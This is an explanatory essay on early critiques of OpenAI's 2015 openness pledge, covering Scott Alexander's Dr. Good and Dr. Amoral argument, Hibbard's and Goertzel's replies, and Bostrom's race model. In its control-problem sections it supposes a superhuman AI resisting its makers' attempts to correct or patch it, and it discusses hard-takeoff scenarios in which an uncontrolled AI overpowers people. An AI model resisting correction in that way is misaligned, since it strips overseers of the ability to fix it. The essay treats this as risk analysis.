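# Early Critiques of OpenAI's Promise of Openness, 2015 to 2017

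## What did OpenAI say about openness when it launched?

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company, best known today for the chatbot ChatGPT. It began as a non-profit research laboratory, which its founders announced on 11 December 2015 with a promise to spread AI as widely as they could. Within a week, outside writers objected that nobody should freely hand out a sufficiently powerful AI, and that a laboratory committed to sharing might help the least careful developer. The founders promised different things in different places, and much of the dispute depends on exactly what they promised.

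### The founders and the money

OpenAI's co-chairs were Sam Altman, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX. Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher from Google, became research director. Greg Brockman, who had been chief technology officer at the payments company Stripe, took the same job at OpenAI. Seven other engineers and scientists joined them as founding members.

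In October 2015, Altman (2015) announced in *YC Research* that Y Combinator was starting a research arm for work that does not suit a start-up. According to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman commits $10M to start Y Combinator research lab*, everyone would get the research arm's intellectual property free, though its researchers would decide when to release it. OpenAI grew out of this project and was the first group to affiliate with it.

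OpenAI (2015) published its launch post under the names of Brockman and Sutskever. The post listed the donors as Altman, Brockman and Musk, the investors Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston and Peter Thiel, and the organisations Amazon Web Services, Infosys and YC Research. Together they had "committed $1 billion", and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

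That figure was partly meant to impress. Brockman and Altman had first planned to raise $100 million. In November 2015 Musk told Brockman that $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and offered to cover whatever other donors did not. The emails are in *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v Altman*, a compilation of the founders' correspondence made public through Musk's federal lawsuit against Altman. Responding to an earlier suit by Musk, OpenAI (2024) said the non-profit had actually received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

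### What the launch post promised

Only a few sentences of the post deal with sharing. The founders promised that OpenAI's patents, "if any", would "be shared with the world". They made a weaker commitment on research, saying that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work", whether as papers, blog posts or code. They did not require any kind of work to be published or set a deadline for publishing results. They also wrote that OpenAI would collaborate freely with other institutions and that it expected to work with companies to put new technologies to use.

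The post contains no promise about trained models. A trained model consists largely of numbers, called weights, that a computer has adjusted by processing data. Someone who has the code but not the weights must repeat the training, which requires the data and computing power. Developers now use the term "open weights" for releasing the weights, with or without the code and data.

OpenAI's certificate of incorporation contains a similar hedge. The founders' lawyer filed it in Delaware three days before the launch, and OpenAI later attached it to a California filing, the *Initial Registration Form* (2017). Under the certificate, the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Both "seek to" and "when applicable" leave OpenAI room to withhold technology.

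The best-known line of the post exists in two versions. On OpenAI's website it now reads that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". But when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, reprinted the post on launch day in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), the line ended "as is possible safely". The BBC's *Tech giants pledge $1bn for 'altruistic AI' venture, OpenAI* and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) have the same ending. Other writers that December quoted the line without "safely", and it is unclear which version came first. The word matters because it reserved a right for the founders to hold things back, rather than limiting distribution only by what they could manage.

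The founders were plainer in their drafts than in the published post about what they wanted to prevent by distributing AI. On 8 December, Musk sent Altman an opening paragraph that said the aim of spreading the technology was to keep its power from being "overly concentrated". An hour later, Altman revised this to say that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few". The published post kept the ideal of broad distribution but left out both phrases and the fear behind them. In the same exchange, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. This may help explain why the founders gave publication such prominence, since researchers generally like to publish.

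The founders had also discussed limits in private. Three weeks before the launch, Altman sent an email proposing a bylaw that would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI (2024) later published the email, but readers of the launch post could not have known about the proposal.

Reporters tended to describe a stronger promise than the post contained. On launch day, Higginbotham (2015) wrote in Fortune's *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* that any advances "will be made publicly available". Three days later, in the same magazine's *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines*, Lashinsky (2015) described a plan to fund research that "can be widely shared", which is closer to the post.

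### How open other laboratories already were

AI researchers were already sharing their work when OpenAI launched. The announcement coincided with the Neural Information Processing Systems conference in Montreal, then the largest technical meeting in AI, where researchers from companies and universities present new methods. MIT Technology Review reported that most of the programme was new mathematics and algorithms for machine learning.

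Companies were also giving away tools. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015) reported OpenAI's launch alongside three other recent announcements. Toyota planned to invest $1 billion in AI and robotics research. Google had made TensorFlow, its software for building and training machine-learning systems, open source. Facebook was doing the same with the design of Big Sur, a server full of the graphics chips needed for such training. Open-source software is code published under a licence that lets anyone read, run, change and share it. For hardware, the equivalent is publishing the design so that others can build it.

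These gifts were substantial but limited to equipment. An outsider could use TensorFlow to build a model, but did not get access to Google's data or data centers.

In encouraging its staff to publish papers and code, OpenAI was doing roughly what its commercial rivals did, but it had no shareholders to satisfy and its founders were looking further ahead. They described the AI of 2015 as "impressive but narrow", good at recognising objects in images, at speech and at translation. MIT Technology Review thought that matching even a toddler's intelligence would take much more than the methods then available. Few people saw much danger in publishing an image classifier, but the founders were also talking about machines that might one day match people at virtually every intellectual task, and the prospect of sharing those alarmed the critics.

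### The interview with Steven Levy

Musk and Altman made the boldest statements in an interview with the technology journalist Steven Levy, published on the publishing site Medium at the time of the launch. Most of the early critics drew on it. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander quoted it at length in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?*, the most extensive of the early attacks.

When asked how the project came about, Musk described two schools of thought, one favoring many AIs and the other a small number. "We think probably many is good," he told Levy, adding that it was also good to tie AI to individual human will as far as possible. Altman likewise said that AI should empower individuals and be freely available to everyone, rather than be "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human".

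Levy then asked whether OpenAI's own work might surpass human intelligence, raising the prospect of superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Altman expected that it would, but said "it will just be open source and useable by everyone" instead of by Google alone. He then made the promise that critics would quote most: "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone." Some open-source licences require people who adapt the work to share their own versions. Altman waived that requirement, so a company could build a private product on OpenAI's public research.

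The launch post had only encouraged researchers to publish, but Altman guaranteed that "anything", including a superhuman AI, would be "useable by everyone". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper on the subject circulated in 2016, used "openness" as shorthand for promptly releasing all relevant source code and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. Altman's guarantee goes beyond that, since a person can read every paper about a system and still be unable to run it. A spoken answer should perhaps not be given too much weight, and the founders later gave the word "open" a narrower meaning. Still, the critics were entitled to take Altman at his word, because he was a co-chair speaking on the record to introduce the organisation, and Levy had asked him about the case that mattered.

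Musk justified sharing by telling Levy, in a passage The Kurzweil Library also quoted, that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". If everyone had AI powers, he said, no individual or small group could hold an "AI superpower" over the rest.

Levy asked whether the founders would be empowering him if he were Dr. Evil, the villain of the Austin Powers films, and used OpenAI's work. Musk called it an excellent question that they had "debated quite a bit". Altman said that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and he likewise thought it far more likely that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". A single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, he said, would have nothing to counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

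In his reply, Altman concedes that Dr. Evil would get the AI, but he claims that everybody else would get it too, and that this would be safer than a world with a single dominant system. He compares only these two futures and leaves out the ones in between, such as one where a handful of cautious laboratories publish some things and withhold others.

### The openness premise as an argument

The launch post contains no argument that wide access makes AI safe. It appeals to liberty and to the benefit of humanity. The safety case, which we can call the openness premise, has to be put together from the interview, and it runs roughly like this:

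1. The main danger is a single AI, far stronger than anything else, in the hands of one person or company (or in nobody's hands).
2. If many people have AIs of similar strength, those AIs can check one another, and since most people mean well, most of the checking will be directed at bad actors.
3. Giving AI away is how many people come to have AIs of similar strength.
4. So AI should be shared as widely as possible.

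The founders had held something like this view for months. Altman wrote to Musk in June 2015 that the mission would be to build the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment, "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". They were also thinking of Google in particular. A month earlier, Altman had told Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did so first. Google owned DeepMind, then the leading laboratory, and in February 2016 Musk wrote that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". That was Musk's description of a rival, not DeepMind's own, but it explains why the founders saw a single AI controlled by a few people as a real danger.

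Agents can check one another only if they are similarly strong, a condition Altman did not mention to Levy. Brockman did mention it in March 2016, in an answer he drafted for a Wired fact-checker and cleared with Musk. He wrote that many agents "with about the same capabilities" could keep any one bad actor in check, but added that he would not claim to have all the answers. It is far from obvious that sharing code makes agents equally strong, because the same program does more on a thousand machines than on one. On launch day Musk told the new staff that other organisations had them "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin", and those organisations could download whatever OpenAI released and run it on their larger clusters.

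Critics also attacked two less visible assumptions. One is that AI improves slowly enough for many people to have comparable systems at the same time. The opposite is a hard takeoff, a jump from weak AI to superintelligence so fast that people have little time to react. Slate Star Codex illustrates it with an AI that is about as clever as a cow on the first of January and has begun building a ring around the sun by the first of February. In that scenario, whoever starts slightly ahead may be impossible to catch within a month, and the other AIs have no chance to act as a check.

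The other assumption is that people who have an AI can direct it. Ensuring that they can is known as the control problem, which is how to design an AI system that does what its designers intend. Programmers know a small version of it, since computers follow instructions even when these don't express what the programmer wanted. In ordinary software someone notices the mistake and fixes it, but an AI more capable than its makers might resist the correction. Altman came close to the subject when he spoke of the one powerful AI going "off the rails", but he proposed the same remedy for that as for Dr. Evil, which was more AIs.

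## Why did Slate Star Codex think open AI was dangerous?

Scott Alexander published "Should AI Be Open?" on 17 December 2015, six days after OpenAI's launch. He thought the founders were guarding against the abuse of AI by its owners in a way that increased a larger danger, that somebody careless would switch on an AI that nobody could control and it would end the human race.

### The Model T bomb

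Slate Star Codex begins with an alternative history of nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells had predicted atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, and Alexander imagines a group of rich and powerful people who take the idea seriously. They worry that the first country with the bomb will rule the world, so in 1920 they start their own Manhattan Project. They grow more worried when they learn that a bomb needs uranium, which is rare enough for one country or alliance to corner the supply. Their physicists then invent a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone who understands the principles can build from Ford Model T parts. But a bomb with a mistake in it usually explodes on the workbench and destroys the hemisphere. Satisfied that nobody can now monopolise the weapon, the group posts instructions to every household in the world, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

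Altman had told Steven Levy that most humans are good and that having many AIs would keep the occasional bad actor in check. The story works as a reply because nobody in it attacks anybody. A kind person who makes a mistake with a Model T bomb kills as many people as a cruel one, and the neighbours' bombs don't protect anyone from that mistake.

*will openai inadvertently create the problem it is trying to solve* (2015), a blog post from the same month, made a simpler nuclear comparison. It asked whether we should make bombs easy for everyone to build, on the theory that more good people than bad would have them, though it admitted that AI differs from bombs. An obvious reply is that nuclear-armed states have deterred one another for decades. Alexander's version is harder to answer because it concerns accidents, which deterrence does not prevent.

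Still, in the parable Alexander assumes much of what he needed to show. He stipulates that the bomb requires no scarce material and that it normally fails by killing nearly everyone. Real nuclear bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments can monitor. AI also has many uses that aren't destructive. Giving everyone something like a Model T bomb would be mad, and Alexander spends most of the post trying to show that advanced AI might be like that.

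### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Levy had asked whether OpenAI would be empowering someone like Dr. Evil. Alexander thought the greater danger was a superintelligence that nobody could control. If Dr. Evil really had a usable superintelligence, he wrote, we should "cry tears of joy", because at least somebody would be controlling it.

Alexander proposed a race between two other characters and credited the idea to Nick Bostrom, who later discussed such races more fully in *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test a design for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about that and wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Alexander had always hoped for an unfair one, in which the best researchers saw what was at stake and joined Dr. Good's team. With a big enough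 lead, that team could discover the basic principles of AI and then hold off building a superintelligence until it was sure of the design. But if the team publishes its findings, it loses that lead, because Dr. Amoral can download the plans and run them on his supercomputer.

From this Alexander concludes that open release lets the most careless person in the world determine how long a finished design is tested before someone switches it on. If only the leading developer has the design, testing lasts as long as that developer chooses or can stay ahead, whichever is shorter. If everybody has it, testing lasts only as long as the least patient developer is willing to wait. Adding one reckless person to the group can shorten that time, and no number of careful people can make up for it. Altman was relying on what most people would do with AI, but Alexander thought a single reckless developer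 was enough to make open release dangerous.

The argument has less force against a laboratory that isn't in the lead, since it has less to give away. It also applies only if the release is complete enough for Dr. Amoral to run, and a paper describing one new technique would not be enough. But Alexander was responding to an actual promise by Altman, who had told Levy that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone.

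### Why AI might improve suddenly

If AI improves slowly, a careless developer gets a system only slightly better than last year's and perhaps causes a slightly worse accident. Alexander's argument in Slate Star Codex therefore depends on a hard takeoff, and he gives several reasons to expect one.

Scott Alexander's main argument for a sudden jump in AI ability comes from evolution. He estimates that it took twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but only a few tens of thousands of years to get from there to people with nuclear weapons. He imagines a scale of intelligence based on how much evolutionary work each animal required, with nematode worms at 1, cows at 90, chimpanzees at 99, *Homo erectus* at 99.9 and modern humans at 100. Nearly all the differences that matter in practice fall at the very top of the scale, so an AI climbing it at a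 steady pace would seem to go from useless to overwhelming almost at once.

He also thought that human intelligence was held back by fairly trivial limits that computers don't have. A bigger brain would not fit through the birth canal, and faster-growing neurons might cause cancer. Researchers might therefore have to do the hard design work only until an AI was as intelligent as a cow. They could then reach human level by increasing the number of simulated neurons to 100 billion, and superintelligence by increasing it to a trillion.

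A commenter called Gbdub pointed out under the post that brain size can't be all that matters, since blue whales have larger brains than humans but aren't more intelligent. A small dog is also cleverer than a cow, despite having a smaller brain. The scientist Bill Hibbard (2016) added in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that mammal brains vary in volume by a factor of ten thousand, yet their network diameter, roughly the number of connections separating one neuron from another, stays at about 2.6. As brains get larger, each neuron has more connections. If AI works the same way, ten times the neurons will need more than ten times the connections.

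Alexander was right that size matters a great deal. Developers have since made AI far more capable largely by building bigger models and training them on more data. But each tenfold increase in size has meant buying more chips and electricity, which is much harder than editing a line of code.

The post imagines an AI that goes from cow-level intelligence to building a ring around the sun in a month, and that also proves the Riemann hypothesis. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. That proof followed eleven years of progress rather than one month, so it isn't evidence for such an abrupt takeoff. Alexander still expects fast change. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), published on Slate Star Codex's successor, Astral Codex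 Ten, he describes a possible shift from a basically normal world to one under a superintelligence in "a year or two".

### Why a superhuman AI might be hard to control

Alexander's other condition is that the control problem is difficult. He starts with Google Maps, which has a simple task. Google's engineers have worked on it for years and tens of millions of people use it every day, but it still occasionally directs someone off a cliff. Google patches the program when that happens, but an AI more powerful than its makers might prevent them from patching it.

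It would not help if the AI understood what its makers had meant. Alexander imagines aliens landing and telling us that they had created us, had made a mistake, and had really intended us to eat our children. If they asked us to line up for the corrected gene, we would fight them, because we would understand their intention but not share it.

Developers would thus have to get the AI's goals right before it became too powerful to correct, which means testing it while it is weak. Alexander doubts that such tests are reliable if the AI advances quickly from cow-level to superhuman intelligence, because a superhuman AI has many more ways to cause trouble. He thinks a lot of careful work on the weak versions might solve the problem, but open release takes away the time to do it.

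A commenter called Daniel objected that researchers could check whether AI gets harder to control as it becomes more intelligent. If AI at the level of a rat has worse bugs than AI at the level of a flatworm, he argued, we will have a warning, and a non-profit that publishes its results is well placed to give it. Alexander replied with the example of contraception. Evolution gave animals an urge to have sex, which reliably produced offspring in everything from flatworms to monkeys. Nobody could have predicted from studying rats that humans would become clever enough to invent contraceptives.

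The example shows that a goal can work at every level tested and fail at the next, but it does not show how often to expect this. Daniel's point still holds for failures that appear early. However, it supports publishing test results, which a laboratory can do without publishing the code that Dr. Amoral wants.

### Where Alexander grants that openness helps

The two conditions together give four possible worlds. Alexander touches on these worlds at different points in Slate Star Codex, and he agrees with OpenAI about one of them.

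| | Control is easy | Control is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | Openness helps. Many people have similar AIs, and nobody can gain too much power by owning the only one. | Alexander hardly discusses this case. He assumes that people will have time to adjust their AIs until they cooperate. |
| Hard takeoff | Openness is dangerous. Dr. Evil could use the research to overpower a government before it could respond. | Openness is disastrous. The most careless developer starts an AI that nobody can direct or correct. |

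Alexander presents the decision as a trade between the top left and the bottom right, but the other two cells also matter. With a hard takeoff and easy control, it is reasonable to fear sharing research with Dr. Evil, but also to fear withholding it, since whoever is slightly ahead will soon be unstoppable. Alexander settles this in one sentence, saying that we shouldn't be giving Dr. Evil all our research.

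The slow and hard case looks most like the present as Alexander describes it. In August 2026 he wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that nobody currently knows how to align AI, meaning how to give it the intended goals, and that the best open-weight models were about six months behind the best closed ones. He was neutral about open weights, partly because six months would give the owners of safe closed models time to prepare for dangerous open ones. So a difficult control problem does not by itself make him oppose openness, as long as people have time to react.

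Versions of the Slate Star Codex post differ in how confident Alexander sounds. In the present version, he asks what would happen if we didn't live in a world where progress is slow and control is easy. In the copy that the Future of Life Institute dates to 17 December 2015, he asserts that we don't, and that AI becomes superhuman very quickly and is very difficult to control without preparation. Another blog's excerpt, posted on 26 December 2015, has the same assertion, so he probably softened it later. He strengthened a different passage. In the older text he calls OpenAI's strategy "a lot more problematic" in a hard takeoff, and in the present one he says it "stops being useful".

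### The harms OpenAI might have been trying to prevent

A risk of extinction might be worth taking if the alternative were bad enough. Alexander complains in Slate Star Codex that he can't tell what alternative the founders have in mind, so he considers the possibilities.

Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, argues that competition could weaken a company that dominated AI as Microsoft once dominated operating systems. People were terrified of what Microsoft might do with Windows, and then Apple and Google outcompeted it. If a company did use AI to become too powerful, the government could break it up or regulate it. He also argues that AI may not benefit only the rich, because software costs almost nothing to copy and companies already give away products that took millions of hours to make. The rich might get premium AIs, but he finds that hard to weigh against the likely destruction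 of humanity.

A company could overpower the government only by becoming more powerful than the army before anyone could respond. That would require a hard takeoff, in which OpenAI's plan no longer works. The last possibility is that a company builds such an AI in secret. Alexander admits this is "sort of scary" but isn't very worried about it. He asks whether Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, would be a worse ruler than the ones we have if he had a superintelligent adviser and scarcity had ended. He would prefer constitutional government, but again he considers losing it far less serious than extinction.

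He supports this with the history of nuclear weapons. The United States was for a time the only country with the bomb, mostly failed to press its advantage, and let the Soviet Union steal the designs. Several countries now have nuclear weapons, and he considers things "pretty okay". A commenter called Hackworth disputed that assessment, citing the Cuban missile crisis and the false alarm of an American attack that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov chose not to believe. These near-misses strengthen the case against spreading dangerous technology, but they don't show that a monopoly is safe. The American monopoly lasted only four years, so it is little evidence of how a ruler would behave with a permanent lead.

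Alexander may underestimate the danger of concentrated power. He is surely right that extinction is worse than rule by Larry Page, but he compares how bad the outcomes are and says much less about how likely they are, or how much openness would change the odds. If extinction is ten times as bad as a permanent dictatorship, for example, openness must prevent more than ten dictatorships for every extinction it causes to do more good than harm. Neither Alexander nor OpenAI estimated that ratio.

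He also seems too confident in government. Hibbard replied that AI's complexity makes it an ideal candidate for regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the officials who should regulate it. He feared social manipulation most. Internet companies already made their money by persuading users to buy products and support candidates, and an AI could hide persuasion in ordinary conversation. A company with such an AI could change voters' opinions, which would make an elected government a weak check on it.

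A hard takeoff also makes concentration of power harder to set aside. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, a July 2026 post by a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, notes that a steep enough rise in capability concentrates power by default, because a small initial lead quickly becomes overwhelming. Openness and single ownership are therefore both most dangerous when takeoff is fast. Alexander shows that OpenAI's remedy fails in a hard takeoff, but the founders' worry about concentrated power is still a good one.

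He seems to have come to agree with much of this. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the 2015 post, he joked about the horror of a world where the rich had "more power" than the rest of us. In the current text they have "nicer things", so the joke no longer treats unequal power as trivial. By July 2026 he described the likely outcome of an uncontrolled takeoff as "oligarchy or extinction". That month he also argued, in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, that the company that wins the AI race might end up with all the income that now goes to workers. He may well still worry most about extinction, but he no longer dismisses the danger of oligarchy.

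### Bill Hibbard's reply

Hibbard's reply to Alexander grew out of a petition titled *Transparent AI*. In early 2016 Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues, in *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, called for developers to be open about what AI is used for and how it works. Like Alexander, they expected that groups that felt they were falling behind in a race would risk other people's safety. But they drew the opposite conclusion, that the public should be able to see and stop those risks.

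Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, objected on 15 March in a thread in the petition's discussion group, *Getting the word out about the petition* (2016). She favoured transparency but thought it dangerous to open-source advanced AI, especially buggy code that laypeople might run. Hibbard replied the next day. That August, Krakovna's *Clopen AI* (2016) listed the main contributions to the debate, including "Should AI Be Open?" and "a response to the latter", without naming the response's author. The response is almost certainly Hibbard's *Defense*, which has the same date as his reply to Krakovna and argues against Alexander's post, citing it by title.

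Hibbard's main argument was that the first human-level AI would need so much computing power that only a few institutions could run one. The winner of the race would already be using its machines fairly efficiently, which would leave little room for a sudden jump. The AI would also need time to gain knowledge, because it could do so only by interacting with the world. Hibbard therefore thought a hard takeoff was unlikely. He also thought a secret project would be hard to hide, so governments could find Dr. Amoral and stop him. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) compared this to detecting nuclear weapons and suggested looking for heavy use of processors, electricity and network bandwidth.

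This restores the scarce ingredient, uranium, that Alexander's parable had removed, and a later estimate supports Hibbard on this point. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that training one leading model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, so instructions alone would not let a household train one.

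But Alexander had in mind well-funded teams that were already racing, so Dr. Amoral could be a team with enough computers rather than a household. In a private email quoted by Simon Willison's Weblog (2024), Ilya Sutskever restated the argument and specified someone unscrupulous with an "overwhelming amount of hardware". Hardware may also become less of a barrier. Astral Codex Ten warns that an AI that takes a city-sized data center to train today may later need only a university's hardware. There is also no clear reason to expect the first human-level AI to be efficient. If it is wasteful, its makers could improve it quickly without buying more chips.

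Hibbard also rejected the openness premise. Even in a slow takeoff, he expected a few large AIs rather than many equal ones, because an intelligent AI earns money that its owner can spend on more intelligence. He wanted openness so that outsiders could check what the owners were doing. "But how do we know 'Dr. Good' really is good?" he asked, and he pointed to Volkswagen, which had used trade secrecy to hide what its emissions software did. The question is fair, since anyone who recommends secrecy is asking the public to trust whoever leads AI development. But his argument does not quite justify open source, because inspectors could have caught Volkswagen by reading the code without everybody else getting a copy.

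Ben Goertzel, one of the petition's other authors, challenged a different assumption a few days later. In The Multiverse According to Ben's *Transparent AGI* (2016), he conceded that secrecy might make sense if powerful AI depended on one simple trick and we trusted the people who knew it. But he expected powerful AI to be a complicated system that would take years to build. He thought its secrets would leak as employees changed jobs, and that a large community would make it more robust than a closed group could.

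Alexander now says something similar about his old argument. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that he and others objected to OpenAI's plan before they knew about "compute, training, or scaling", and assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak. Had that been true, anyone with an open model could have become a leading laboratory. In practice, they can use the model but can't improve on it, which he finds less frightening.

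### What Alexander hoped the founders knew

In the 2015 post, Alexander counted Musk, Altman and Thiel, who were all involved in OpenAI, among people who had read Bostrom and worried about AI. He ended by saying his biggest hope was that the founders were smarter than he was and knew something he didn't. Failing that, he hoped they had made a simple mistake, because he expected them to correct it.

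Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog, feared that OpenAI's founders understood the risk and had gone ahead anyway. People in the field had given him the impression that competition was intensifying and that various Dr. Amorals were moving faster than anyone had expected. In that light, OpenAI looked to him like "an act of desperation", a gamble by a Dr. Good who could not be careful and still keep up without help from academics and open-source programmers. If that was the strategy, he would not question the decision. He only hoped that the founders would not skimp on safety research and would "have a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly".

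A laboratory with such a process would not make everything available to everyone, so Alexander was in effect hoping that Altman had not meant what he told Levy. There was some reason for this hope, since Altman had already privately proposed his bylaw on dangerous technology.

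## How did Bostrom argue that openness could make an AI race less safe?

Nick Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, made the academic case against OpenAI's plan in *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*. His institute issued the paper as a technical report in 2016, and O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016), a column of links for technologists, included it on 4 May. The journal Global Policy published it in May 2017. Bostrom worries about much the same race that Alexander described with Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral, but he works out more carefully how sharing would change it. His acknowledgements thank Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the founders of DeepMind, the laboratory OpenAI's founders most wanted to beat. Readers may want to know of this connection, though it doesn't count against his argument.

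Bostrom asks what would happen if developers became somewhat more open than they already were, which is a narrower question than Alexander's. Even the most open laboratory could be more open, for instance by putting always-on webcams in its offices. He calls his conclusions "tentative and preliminary" and does not tell OpenAI to change course.

Bostrom judges openness by its effect on the control problem and on what he calls the political problem, which is how to ensure that the people or institutions empowered by advanced AI use it for the common good.

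### Why Bostrom gives little weight to speed

One worry about openness is that it will make AI arrive sooner, and Bostrom thinks it probably would, because shared code spreads existing techniques and saves researchers from repeating one another's work. A rule forcing everyone to share might instead delay AI, since companies invest less in ideas they can't profit from. A single laboratory that chooses to share, as OpenAI proposed, mostly avoids that problem, but he cites an economic model in which a philanthropic project can slow growth by crowding out commercial research.

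Faster progress could save many lives, because almost 1% of the world's population dies each year and a superintelligence that arrived even slightly earlier might cure diseases. It might also arrive in time to prevent a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. But people would have less time to solve the control problem. Bostrom expects safety researchers to publish most of their work anyway, so extra openness would help them less than it would help the people making AI more capable.

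Bostrom doesn't think any of this matters much, because slightly more openness would only slightly change when advanced AI arrives. That argument is reasonable for the marginal change he is considering, but it would be weaker if every leading laboratory released everything.

### How a close race takes away the option to pause

Bostrom worries much more about how close the race would be. Developers differ in their algorithms, computing power and data. If they all publish their algorithms and code, they differ only in computing power and data, so *Strategic implications of openness in AI development* predicts that more developers will have AI nearly as good as the best.

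A shorter lead matters most if some of the safety work has to wait until the AI is almost finished. Bostrom imagines a control method that takes six months to design, build and test once the rest of the system works. A developer with a nine-month lead could do that work and still be three months ahead. If sharing had cut its lead to two months, a rival would catch up four months before the work was done. The careful developer would then lose first place, and perhaps its influence over what happened next, to a rival that had skipped the work.

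The number of rivals close behind also matters. If each independently has a one in ten chance of being willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 27% with three rivals and 88% with twenty. Bostrom adds that a larger group would find it harder to agree on a common pause.

A close race also discourages safety measures that make an AI less capable. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a big lead, or a coalition with most of the world's computing power, could accept the slower AI for a while and use the time to find a more efficient method or persuade other countries to ban the unsafe version. A developer with a small lead would fall behind as soon as it switched the safety measure on.

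The argument depends on the safety work having to come late, since nobody would need to pause if researchers could finish it years in advance. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) assumes that safety research will go fastest in the weeks and months after developers have a system capable of general human-level work, because they can then study that system instead of guessing about it. He finds it relatively attractive for the leader to use its lead to pause at that point, since this needs no new regulator and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that leads are now only "a small number of months", which would barely cover the six months in his earlier example.

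The argument also depends on algorithms being an important part of the lead. If one company has far more computers than anyone else, publishing its code won't bring many rivals up to its level. Sharing could still do harm in that case if a careful laboratory with few computers was ahead only because of a clever algorithm.

### A mathematical model of the race

Bostrom had already helped to model such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

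A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

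The calculation is easiest when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team reduces its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut only makes its own AI more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*). If that number is above 1, teams choose complete safety. The race therefore becomes less safe with more teams or more enmity.

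When every team knows everyone's capability, safety depends on the gap between the best two teams. The runner-up can win only if its safety level is lower than the leader's by more than that gap. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.6 can maintain a safety level of 0.6, because the runner-up would have to abandon all precautions to overtake it. The chance of disaster is then 40%. If the gap shrinks to 0.1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%, which illustrates Bostrom's argument about pausing.

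In the intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability. The table shows the chance of disaster in all three cases, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

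The teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, but it can win only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, strong teams also take risks if they are close in capability, which happens more often than all the teams being weak, so public knowledge is the most dangerous case in the first row. The third row shows that teams knowing only their own capability can be more dangerous than public knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters less.

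In a footnote, Bostrom uses this result to warn that transparency about capabilities could make a race worse even if it helped nobody build an AI. The information in the model is about how good the teams are, and no team shares its code, so the result is not a finding about open source.

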